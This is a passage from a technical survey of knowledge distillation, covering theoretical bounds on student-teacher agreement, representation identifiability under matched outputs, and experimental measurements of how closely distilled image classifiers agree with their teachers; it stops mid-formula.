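Agreement on the transfer set guarantees nothing about other inputs without an assumption about how quickly the difference between the two networks' outputs can change. Suppose it changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs. Then at any input x, the difference is at most the largest difference on the transfer set plus K times the distance from x to the nearest transfer input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, prove a bound of this kind for a student that learns from a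 teacher on a dataset the teacher never trained on. The bound weakens quickly with distance. In the parabola example, if the slopes of teacher and student both stay between −2 and 2, K is 4, so perfect agreement on the left half still allows a difference of 4 at x = 1.

### Matching under noise also matches slopes

Adding small random noise to the transfer inputs extends the comparison a little way beyond them, and it has a second effect. Let h(x) = f(x) − s(x) be the difference between teacher and student for one output. Add noise ξ to the input, with each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². For small noise,

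h(x + ξ) ≈ h(x) + ∇h(x)·ξ

where ∇h(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of h along each input direction. Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms, h(x)², 2h(x) ∇h(x)·ξ, and (∇h(x)·ξ)². On average over the noise, the middle term vanishes because ξ has mean zero. The last becomes σ²‖∇h(x)‖², because the entries of ξ are independent and each has variance σ². So

average of h(x + ξ)² ≈ h(x)² + σ² ‖∇f(x) − ∇s(x)‖²

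The first term is the usual matching loss at x. The second penalises differences between the slopes of the two networks there, although the training algorithm never computes those slopes. With several outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian, and Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that matching Jacobians amounts to ordinary distillation with noisy inputs. They describe the remaining error as order σ⁴, but a fuller expansion adds another term of order σ², h(x) times the sum of the second derivatives of h. This term is zero where the outputs already agree and, in ReLU networks, wherever the noise doesn't carry the input across a kink.

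If the teacher is again f(x) = −x² and the transfer set contains only the inputs −1 and 0, the student s(x) = x matches the teacher at both inputs, so its matching loss is zero. But the teacher's slopes at these points are 2 and 0, while the student's slope is 1 everywhere. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the inputs raises the average squared difference at each point to 0.0103, of which 0.01 comes from the difference in slopes. Training on the noisy inputs would therefore move the student away from the straight line, but it would still provide no information about the teacher's output at x = 1.

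The slopes of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs can carry a lot of information. An MNIST classifier takes 784 pixels and outputs ten logits, so its Jacobian, the matrix of these slopes, has 7,840 entries per image. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments on standard image datasets, penalties based on Jacobians improved distillation and made the trained networks more robust to noisy inputs.

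### When an imperfect copy beats its teacher

So far a difference between student and teacher has counted as a failure, which is right if the goal is fidelity. If the goal is accuracy and the teacher makes mistakes, a student that can't reproduce those mistakes may do better than the teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions that guarantee the student does better. A 2023 experiment by Collin Burns and colleagues motivated the paper. In it, GPT-4, trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2 on the true task.

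Write r for the true function, and measure the distance between two functions by their mean squared difference over 𝒟. The possible students must form a convex class, meaning that any weighted average of two students is also a possible student. The class must contain r, and training must find the student s closest to the teacher f. Then

(student's squared error) ≤ (teacher's squared error) − (squared student–teacher disagreement)

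For example, a function's outputs on two inputs can be drawn as a point in the plane, with error measured as the sum of squared differences. The truth is at (0, 0) and the teacher at (3, 4), so the teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Students can lie only on the horizontal axis, which is convex and contains the truth. The closest student to the teacher is (3, 0). Its disagreement with the teacher is 16 and its squared error is 9, which equals 25 − 16. The student has all of the teacher's horizontal error but none of its vertical error, because it cannot leave the axis.

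The general proof replaces the equality in Pythagoras's theorem with an inequality. Since f − r = (f − s) + (s − r), the teacher's squared error is the squared disagreement plus the student's squared error plus twice the average of (f − s)(s − r). That average can't be negative. If it were, moving s slightly toward r would bring it closer to the teacher, and by convexity the new point would also be a possible student, so s would not have been the closest. When the class of students is smaller, the student can improve on the teacher by more than the bound guarantees. If students can only lie between (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the closest one is (2, 0), with a squared disagreement of 17 and a squared error of 4, while the bound allows an error of up to 8.

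Each condition matters:

- **The truth must be in the class.** Move the truth to (3, 4), where the teacher is, and the teacher's error is 0 while the student's is 16. All of the disagreement is now a loss.
- **The class must be convex.** If the only students are (0, 0) and (6, 4), the second is closer to the teacher, and its squared error is 52, more than double the teacher's 25.

The class is convex when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but generally not when training adjusts every layer. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples and for a true function slightly outside the class, with extra error terms. The terms that depend on the sample shrink only as n^(-1/4), where n is the number of inputs, so cutting them by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many inputs.

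In the synthetic tests, the student's gain over the teacher almost equalled the disagreement between them. With the roles swapped, so that the better model taught the worse one, the disagreement almost equalled the student's loss of accuracy. The size of a disagreement therefore does not show whether it helps. That depends on which model can represent the truth better.

On real data the inequality was a good guide but not a strict limit. One test predicted a chemical property of molecules, using eight small teachers and one larger pretrained model as the student. The teacher with the lowest value of its own error minus disagreement, 0.897, produced the best student, but that student's error was 1.071. For all eight teachers, the student's error was higher than the simple inequality allows, by 0.04 to 0.17. The extra terms in the finite-sample version allow for such an excess.

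Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, and therefore to classifiers. They also partly relax the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, with an error term that goes to zero as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity assumption and obtains a similar gain when the student's prediction is close to a kind of average over the possible teachers. It suggests that larger students come closer to this average.

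### Teachers that are wrong about the task

The inequality guarantees only a small gain when the student matches the teacher closely. A student with a very low distillation loss therefore inherits nearly all of its teacher's errors, and the loss does not measure them. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study this case with three small two-layer networks, one each for the true function, the teacher and the student. Every hidden unit of the true function responds to an input factor that the teacher does not use, and a single number sets the factor's strength.

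The student trains only against the teacher, so the missing factor never affects its training. Hara and Hino prove that the student's disagreement with the teacher is the same whatever the factor's strength, while its error on the true task always rises with that strength. They measure both as half the mean squared difference. When the true function had 12 hidden units and the factor's strength was 0.15, the task error exceeded the disagreement by about 0.27. A larger student reduced the disagreement, from about 0.34 with one hidden unit to about 0.09 with several, but hardly changed this gap. These figures come from simplified equations for very large input dimensions, not from trained networks of practical size. Even without this simplification, the disagreement does not depend on the factor.

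A short identity connects this result to the geometric one. For any three functions, with E the half mean squared difference,

E(r, s) − E(f, s) = E(r, f) + average of (r − f)(f − s)

The left side is the gap between task error and mimicry error. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, f − s is zero and the gap equals the teacher's error. In the example with the truth at (0, 0), the teacher at (3, 4) and the student at (3, 0), half the teacher's squared error is 12.5 and the product term is −16, so the gap is −3.5. The student is closer to the truth than to its teacher because the part of the teacher it failed to copy consisted entirely of error. In Hara and Hino's setting, the teacher's error comes from a missing factor, which no student can learn from targets that lack it.

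True labels can supply information that the teacher lacks. Kwon and Ham (2026), in *Black-Box Knowledge Transfer across Distinct Feature Sets*, consider a teacher that users can only query and whose inputs differ from the student's, as when a car maker replaces the sensors that a driving system was built for. They split the true function into a part that the teacher's predictions can explain and a remainder. One network learns the first part from plentiful unlabelled pairs of old and new inputs, with the teacher's predictions as targets. A second network learns the remainder from a small set of true labels. If the teacher is accurate, the remainder is small and the second network mostly fits noise, so the procedure keeps the second network only if it lowers the error on held-out labelled examples.

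## Theory: what matching outputs says about the inside of a network

The guarantees so far concern a student's outputs, but developers also use a network's internal activity. For example, they may train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to detect some property of the input, such as whether an image shows an animal. A probe built for the teacher can carry over to the student only if the two networks' internal activity has a similar structure. A theorem guarantees this similarity for the last layer if the networks' outputs are exactly equal, but the guarantee can fail completely if the outputs are merely close.

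### Networks that score answers with an inner product

In most classifiers and language models, the layers before the last turn the input x into a list of m numbers, called the representation or embedding f(x). The last layer stores a list of m numbers for each possible answer y, called the answer vector or unembedding g(y). The logit of y is the inner product f(x)·g(y), the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax then turns the logits into p(y | x), the probability of each answer given x.

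An image classifier has one answer vector per class, and a language model has one per token. The part that computes f(x) can be any network, so this family includes models with very different architectures.

A network's outputs don't fully determine its representations. If the outputs depend only on the dot products of an m-dimensional representation f(x) with answer vectors g(y), then for any invertible m × m matrix A, a second network with representations A f(x) and answer vectors (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g(y) has the same outputs on every input.

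### Exactly equal outputs

The linear identifiability theorem states that, under one condition, these are the only changes that leave the outputs unchanged. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved an early version in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Suppose two networks have the same possible answers and the same m, and give every answer the same probability on every input. If one of them satisfies the condition, then there is a single invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for all x, where f′ belongs to the second network.

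The proof is short. Dividing the softmax probabilities of two answers removes their common denominator, so for a reference answer y₀

log( p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ) = f(x)·( g(y) − g(y₀) )

If the outputs are equal, the right-hand side is the same for both networks. Writing this equation for m different answers gives Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between answer vectors within each network. If L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x), and the matrix in front of f′(x) doesn't depend on x.

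The condition, called diversity, requires m linearly independent differences between answer vectors, so that L is invertible, and representations that also span all m dimensions. Without it, some part of the representation may have no effect on the output. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answer vectors, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first entry of the representation adds the same amount to all three logits, and this amount cancels in the softmax. A second network can therefore add a non-linear function to that entry without changing any output.

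With k possible answers there are at most k − 1 independent differences. A language model like GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a representation of roughly a thousand dimensions, so it has far more answers than the condition requires. A ten-class image classifier with a 512-dimensional representation can't satisfy the condition, because at least 503 of its dimensions have no influence on the probabilities.

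Where the theorem applies, linear probes carry over exactly. A probe that computes w·f(x) on the first network gives the same result as (Aᵀw)·f′(x) on the second. Distances and angles between representations may differ between the networks, since A can stretch and shear the space.

The theorem doesn't apply to a student whose representation is narrower than its teacher's. If the teacher satisfies diversity, such a student cannot match it exactly. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the student's error. If the teacher's logits vary along m independent directions and the student has only m′ dimensions, the student's mean squared error on the logits is at least the total variation along the m − m′ directions where the teacher's logits vary least.

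### Nearly equal outputs, unrelated representations

Trained students match their teachers' outputs only approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two networks' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations. Their construction works whenever the representation has at least two dimensions and there are more possible answers than dimensions.

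A small version has four classes and two dimensions, so the answer vectors are arrows in the plane. The two networks point them in these directions:

| Class | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | east | east |
| Truck | north | north |
| Ship | west | south |
| Dog | south | west |

In both networks, every answer vector has length ρ. Each image's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as the answer vector of its class, so both networks classify every image correctly. The only difference between them is that the directions for ship and dog are swapped.

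For a cat image, the first network's logits for cat, truck, ship and dog are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0. The second network's are ρ, 0, 0 and −ρ. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is

ρ (1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

and it is the same for images of the other three classes. It equals 0.129 for ρ = 3, 0.033 for ρ = 5 and 0.00045 for ρ = 10. The representations don't change at all as ρ grows, and no linear map turns one set into the other. A linear map that keeps east and north in place keeps every point in place, so it can't move ship from west to south.

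In the first network, a straight line separates the animals (east and south) from the vehicles (north and west), so a linear probe detects animals perfectly. In the second network, the animals are at east and west and the vehicles at north and south. The midpoint between the animals is also the midpoint between the vehicles, so no straight line can separate the two groups, and the best linear probe misclassifies one of the four classes.

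The KL divergence shrinks because lengthening the answer vectors makes both networks more certain. The correct class contributes almost nothing, since both networks' probabilities for it approach 1. A wrong class contributes its probability times the log of the ratio between the two networks' probabilities. That log grows at most in proportion to ρ, while the probability falls exponentially, so the product goes to zero.

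The networks rank the wrong answers differently. Given a cat, the first network ranks ship last and the second ranks dog last. Hinton and colleagues found in these tiny probabilities information about how a teacher generalises, and raising the temperature makes the difference visible again. At ρ = 10 and temperature 10, the KL divergence is 0.124, the same as at ρ = 1 without softening, and multiplying it by Hinton's factor T² gives about 12.

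Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect on a more thoroughly permuted pair, using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates two sets of representations and near 0 when they have no linear relationship. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. The same argument applies to ordinary training on labels, so two networks can both have a loss close to zero on data with one correct label per input and still have representations with no linear relationship.

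The 2025 paper also looked for the effect in networks that were not constructed by hand. These were ResNet18 classifiers with two-dimensional representations, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Images of each class formed a cluster, and some clusters changed places between runs. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the pair shows that networks with similar loss can differ inside, but not that networks with nearly identical outputs do so in practice. Such swaps are probably more common here than in ordinary networks, because two dimensions are very few for ten classes.

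### Distances that do constrain the representation

Closeness in some other distances guarantees similar representations. The 2025 paper defined one that compares the networks' log-probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary, and takes the largest discrepancy over the answers and a chosen set of inputs. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have m dimensions, their dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2mε. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative.

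The 2026 paper uses a simpler measure, the logit distance d. Its square is the average over inputs of Σᵢ (zᵢ − vᵢ)², where z and v are the two networks' logits, each shifted to have mean zero. This is Ba and Caruana's squared error up to a constant factor. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m μ)

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of their m directions. In the four-class example, d² is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 at every length and offers no false reassurance. The actual value is 0.5, because one direction matches perfectly and the other not at all. They prove a similar result for probes: if a linear probe recovers a concept from the teacher, the error of the best probe on the student is at most a constant times d².

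A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if no answer is too unlikely. If both networks give every answer a probability of at least τ, then

d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL

In the four-class example with ρ = 10, the smallest probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The bound then allows d² to be as large as 350 million, while its true value is 200. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't have a τ above 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues also show that the dependence on τ is the best possible apart from logarithmic terms, so a better argument would not help much.

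### Distilled students

The 2026 paper tested these predictions by distilling teachers on three datasets. Synth consists of points from seven classes, arranged on spirals in the plane. CIFAR-100 consists of photographs in 100 classes, and was used with a ResNet50 teacher and smaller ResNet18 students. SUB consists of generated images of 33 bird species, with each image showing one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Its teacher learned both the species and the attributes. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimised the squared logit distance.

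| Dataset | Student's training loss | Class accuracy | KL divergence from teacher | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0.58 |
| Synth | squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.0017 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | squared logit distance | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL | 92.9% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| SUB | squared logit distance | 91.9% | 0.17 | 0.99 |

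On SUB, linear probes recovered the bird's attribute from the teacher's representation 92% of the time. The rate was 72% for students trained with the squared logit distance and only 6% for students trained with KL, compared with 3% for guessing. The KL students still named the species most accurately, slightly ahead of the teacher.

These results show that a student can match its teacher's accuracy while losing nearly everything else that a probe could read from the teacher's last layer. They are weaker evidence for the theorem about small KL divergences. On Synth and SUB, the students trained on KL ended with a higher KL divergence than those trained on logits, so they were further from the teacher by both measures. Part of the gap must therefore come from training, not only from the geometry of the loss. The CIFAR-100 students are a fairer comparison because their KL divergences were nearly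 equal while their canonical correlations differed, but a divergence of 1.3 is large. None of the experiments used language models.

Logit matching also requires a wider representation. When the researchers narrowed the SUB students' representations, those trained on KL matched the teacher's species accuracy with three dimensions, while those trained on logits needed at least six. A logit-matching student needs the extra dimensions because it also has to reproduce the teacher's scores for improbable answers.

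### What a low KL loss does and doesn't establish

Low KL divergence between two networks on fresh inputs is good evidence that they assign similar probabilities to answers. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities they give to any set of answers differ by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.00045 on an input limits the difference to 0.015. At that level, the networks agree on the top answer unless the leading candidates are nearly tied, and they give similar probabilities to every reasonably likely alternative.

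A small KL loss barely constrains the relative probabilities of very unlikely answers, which is where the four-class networks differed. The identifiability proof needs the ratio between every pair of answers, even if one has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other 10⁻¹². Exact agreement fixes all of these ratios. But KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, so any tolerance above zero leaves the ratios among sufficiently improbable answers almost unconstrained. Reducing the KL loss from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore need not bring the student's representation any closer to the teacher's.

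If two networks agree exactly, but only on the transfer set, the proof gives a linear relationship between their representations only on those inputs. The theorem covers only the last representation, and extending it to earlier layers is an open problem. It also does not imply that two networks with matched outputs would respond alike to further training, which later experiments on language models test directly.

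### Whether trained networks converge anyway

The counterexamples prove what is possible, but training may rarely produce anything like them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it, networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even across different kinds of data such as images and text, which suggests that they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

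*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives several plausible reasons for such a tendency, including that gradient descent favours structurally simple representations and that few representations can serve many tasks at once. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) also found evidence consistent with it. They trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in the plane by angle. The wider networks' outputs were closer to one another, by the paper's distance measure, and their representations were more similar.

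Convergence looks stronger on some measures than on others. According to the 2026 paper, Huh and colleagues found only limited convergence with standard linear measures, and much more when they checked whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours. Two networks can give images the same neighbours without sharing the linear structure that a probe relies on. The representations of the SUB students trained on KL did not converge on their teacher's, although the students had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of images. But these were small networks with ten-dimensional representations, and the hypothesis is mainly about large ones, so neither body of evidence shows what happens when a large language model is the teacher.

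## Image classifiers: how closely students come to agree with their teachers

Most direct measurements of how closely students match their teachers come from image classifiers, and two studies from 2021 framed the question. Researchers at Google trained students for far longer than usual and brought their accuracy close to that of a much larger teacher. A group at New York University compared students' answers with their teachers' image by image and found that they often differed, even when the student could have copied the teacher perfectly. These results are compatible because two classifiers can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different images.

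### Long training on identical inputs

In *Knowledge distillation* (2021), Beyer, Zhai and colleagues used a 152-layer teacher, ResNet-152x2, pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs and fine-tuned to each task. Their student, a ResNet-50, needs about a tenth of the computation. They trained it only to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, without true labels.

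Image classifiers usually train on altered copies of each image, such as random crops, a practice called augmentation. In distillation, the teacher and the student need not receive the same altered copy. Beyer and colleagues compared four designs:

- Fixed teacher: the teacher processes each image once, for example as a central crop, and the student trains on random crops of that image against the stored output.
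- Independent noise: teacher and student each receive their own random crop.
- Same view: both networks receive the same random crop.
- Same view plus mixup: the training program also blends pairs of images, pixel by pixel and in random proportions, and gives both networks the same blend.

Beyer and colleagues reserve the term "function matching" for the design with mixup, although all four designs train a student on a teacher's outputs. When both networks receive the same view, the loss compares f(x) with s(x) for a single input x. With a fixed teacher or independent crops, it compares the teacher's output for one crop with the student's output for another. If the teacher processed a whole photograph of a dog and the student's crop contains only the lawn, training pushes the student to answer "dog" for a picture of grass, which the teacher would probably not do. Mixup adds blended images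 to the inputs being compared. A blend of a cat and a lorry has no obvious true label, but the student only has to match the teacher's output for it.

Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, has just 1,020 training images. Students with a fixed teacher reached a much lower training loss on it than students that shared the teacher's view, but they did worse on new images. The best student trained with mixup was 77.5% accurate after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), 92.8% after 10,000, 95.5% after 100,000 and 96.9% after a million. Its teacher reached 97.8%. A ResNet-50 that learned from the labels alone reached 66.4%, while one pretrained on other photographs and then fine-tuned reached 97.5%, slightly more than the distilled student.

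The teacher's accuracy was 83.0% on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 students after different amounts of training.

| Training signal | 30 epochs | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, best recipe | – | 78.1% | 78.2% | 76.6% | – |
| Fixed teacher | 73.8% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
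| Same view | 75.0% | 80.1% | 81.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| Same view plus mixup | 73.9% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.2% | 82.3% |

Students with a fixed teacher got worse when trained beyond 1,200 epochs, as did students trained on labels. Mixup slightly lowered accuracy in the shortest runs, but 1,200 epochs with it gave almost the same accuracy as 4,800 epochs without it. The student of the 83.0% teacher reached 82.3%. The paper's headline figure of 82.8% came from a student with a stronger teacher, which averaged the logits of two large networks.

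Beyer and colleagues suspected that matching a whole function is harder for a training algorithm than fitting fixed labels. In their tests, a same-view student reached 81.4% in 1,200 epochs with Shampoo, an algorithm that accounts for the curvature of the loss, but took 4,800 epochs to reach 81.6% with Adam, a standard algorithm.

Later work confirmed that longer training raises a student's accuracy, but it did not always close the gap to the teacher. *VanillaKD* (2023) trained a ResNet-50 for 4,800 epochs with a teacher that was 86.47% accurate. The student reached 83.08%, better than any of Beyer's students but still 3.4 points below its teacher. *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025) studied CLIP models, which relate images to text. Extending a small student's training from 32 to 96 epochs steadily improved its ImageNet accuracy and made its internal activity more similar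 to the teacher's, but barely helped on tasks that combine images with language.

Beyer and colleagues reported accuracy but did not measure agreement. A teacher with 83.0% accuracy and a student with 82.3% could agree on as few as 65.3% of images, if they never misclassified the same one, or as many as 99.3%, if the student repeated all the teacher's mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that retaining the teacher's score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded.

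### Agreement measured directly

Stanton and colleagues measured agreement between students and teachers, and in their main experiments they trained the students without true labels. In their easiest case, the teacher was a LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on only 200 MNIST digits to an accuracy of about 85%. They distilled it into another LeNet-5 using all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test set. The teacher was wrong on about 15% of the test images, so the student must have repeated nearly all of its mistakes.

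The same procedure worked much less well on CIFAR-100, where the teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the transfer set with synthetic images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-100. Agreement on test images rose as they added more but stayed below 80%.

They also distilled an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks into one, with many kinds of augmentation. Mixup with a temperature of 4 gave the highest agreement, 86%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and mirror images at the same temperature. Students trained with added random noise or photographs of house numbers, which are unrelated to the CIFAR-100 classes, were worse than those trained with ordinary augmentation.

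Similar gaps appeared on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 teachers and students, and on sentiment classification of IMDB film reviews.

| Dataset | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
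| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

Larger ensembles were easier to copy, although one might expect their predictions to be more complicated. Stanton and colleagues suggest this is because averaging more networks smooths the logits of unlikely classes.

The control described earlier, a student distilled from a different teacher, gives a baseline for these agreement rates. If the main student agrees with its teacher on 86% of images and the control student agrees with that same teacher on 84%, only two percentage points of the agreement are specific to that teacher. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the control students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own students did.

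More recent measurements also suggest that students copy their teachers only in part. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher disagreed with a ResNet-50 on 26.4% of ImageNet images. Distillation from the ResNet-50 lowered this to 23.5% at best, a reduction of about a tenth. The probabilities moved much more than the top answers, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, falling from 0.260 to 0.106. A student can come much closer to its teacher's probabilities without changing many top answers, particularly on images where several classes are nearly tied.

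*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found that distillation also brought students closer to their teachers in classifying jets, the sprays of particles that colliders produce. Distillation lowered the KL divergence from the teacher for all 30 teacher-student pairs, by more than half on average. It also moved students toward their teachers' mistakes, including on jets that a student trained alone classified better than the teacher, but it removed many more mistakes than it added.

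### Why a student that beats its teacher has not copied it

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same accuracy, so a student that is one percentage point more accurate must disagree with its teacher on at least 1% of inputs. In Beyer's experiments, the student's accuracy on Food101, a set of food photographs, was 87.2% and the teacher's was 86.2%. The student was also more accurate on two other datasets, but by less than 0.05 points.

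Real students disagree with their teachers much more often than the gain in accuracy requires. In the table above, the student of a single ImageNet teacher was 0.5 points more accurate than the teacher but disagreed with it on 14.5% of images. The student therefore corrected the teacher on at most 7.5% of images and got at most 7% wrong that the teacher got right. Any other disagreements were on images that both networks got wrong in different ways.

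Whether closer copying improves accuracy depends on the teacher. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a single ResNet-56 into an identical network, the student was more accurate than the teacher when the transfer set was small. Adding synthetic images to the set raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy toward the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, because the ensemble was much more accurate than a single network and the student had more to gain from copying it.

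Lanzillotta and colleagues revisited the question in self-distillation, with students that trained on only part of the teacher's data. Students that gained more over training on labels also tended to agree more with their teacher, and the correlation was strong across datasets. They conclude that most of the gain goes along with closer agreement, but that perfect agreement is not necessary, and no student reached it. The correlation does not establish that copying the teacher caused the gain.

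Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students differed from their teachers in a regular way across more than 20 combinations of network and dataset. For each input, they compared the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's top class. In the image experiments, when the teacher was unsure, the student was often even less sure. In most of the language experiments, when the teacher was already certain, the student was even more certain. The pattern also appeared in self-distillation, and often on the training inputs, where the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

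Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the pattern to gradient descent, using linear regression as the example. Gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary a lot. After training for a time t, a model has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the labels' component along a direction, where λ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, which contain only the teacher's share, so its own share is multiplied by the teacher's.

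For example, if a strong direction has λ = 3 and a weak one has λ = 0.5, a teacher trained for one unit of time learns 95% of the strong direction and 39% of the weak one. A student trained for the same time on the teacher's outputs learns 90% of the strong direction (0.95 × 0.95) and 15% of the weak one (0.39 × 0.39). A model trained directly on the labels would have learned 32% of the weak direction by the time it had learned 90% of the strong one. Distillation therefore makes the student rely even more on the strong directions. If the weak ones contain mostly noise, the student is more accurate than its teacher because it has copied less of the noise.

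In this linear model the difference is temporary, because a student trained forever would reach the teacher's share in every direction and become an exact copy. Nagarajan and colleagues observed the same preference for strong directions in small neural networks, but we cannot infer from the linear theory whether a deep student would eventually converge on its teacher.

### Size, architecture and data as explanations

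Stanton and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the low agreement on CIFAR-100. The student's limited capacity is not the main cause, because agreement is also low in self-distillation, where the student has the teacher's architecture and can therefore represent its function. They also gave some students more layers than the networks in the teacher ensemble. Increasing the student's depth from 20 to 56 layers improved agreement slightly, and increasing it from 56 to 110 improved only accuracy.

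The gap doesn't seem to be specific to the ResNet design. In the same augmentation experiment with VGG-16, an older convolutional architecture, student and teacher agreed on at most 85% of test images for every kind of augmentation. The ImageNet results show that the gap isn't limited to small datasets, and the film review results show that it also occurs with text.

Identifiability was a more plausible explanation for the disagreement, since the transfer set might have been too small to determine the teacher's function. But a wide range of augmentations, which in effect supply many more inputs, raised agreement by only one or two percentage points over ordinary crops and mirror images at the same temperature.

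The student might also need inputs that the teacher has not trained on, as Ba and Caruana's results suggested. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images into two halves, trained teacher ensembles on one half, and distilled students on the same half, the other half or both. Students trained on the unseen half agreed more with the teacher but were less accurate than students trained on the teacher's half. Training on both halves gave the best results, but agreement was only about 85%, no better than with augmentation. None of the transfer sets closed most of the gap between student and teacher.

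### Training that stops short of the teacher

If a student cannot match its teacher on the images it trains on, more images will not solve the problem. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 training set, ResNet-56 students agreed with their teachers almost perfectly. But ResNet-56 teachers classify nearly all of their training images correctly and with high confidence, so a student that learns the right answers will agree with them. On inputs the teacher had not trained on, its answers are less certain and harder to match. Agreement on the students' training inputs fell to 95% with 50,000 synthetic images added, and to between 80% and 90% with rotations, vertical flips or changes of colour. With all three combined, it was 60% in self-distillation.

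To study the problem in a simpler setting, Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-20 into an identical network, with only crops and mirror images as augmentation. They replaced batch normalisation because it stores running statistics that can make two networks with identical weights produce different outputs. With this change, a student that learned the teacher's weights would match it exactly.

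The student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training inputs after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 epochs added only about two points. At that pace, perfect agreement would take more than 30,000 further epochs. The usual 300-epoch recipe included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but the longer runs did not, so training time may not explain the whole gain. Replacing ordinary gradient descent with Adam lowered the agreement.

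Their most informative experiment changed the point from which the student started. Let θ_t be the teacher's final weights and θ_r a set of random ones. The student started from the mixture

θ = λ θ_t + (1 − λ) θ_r

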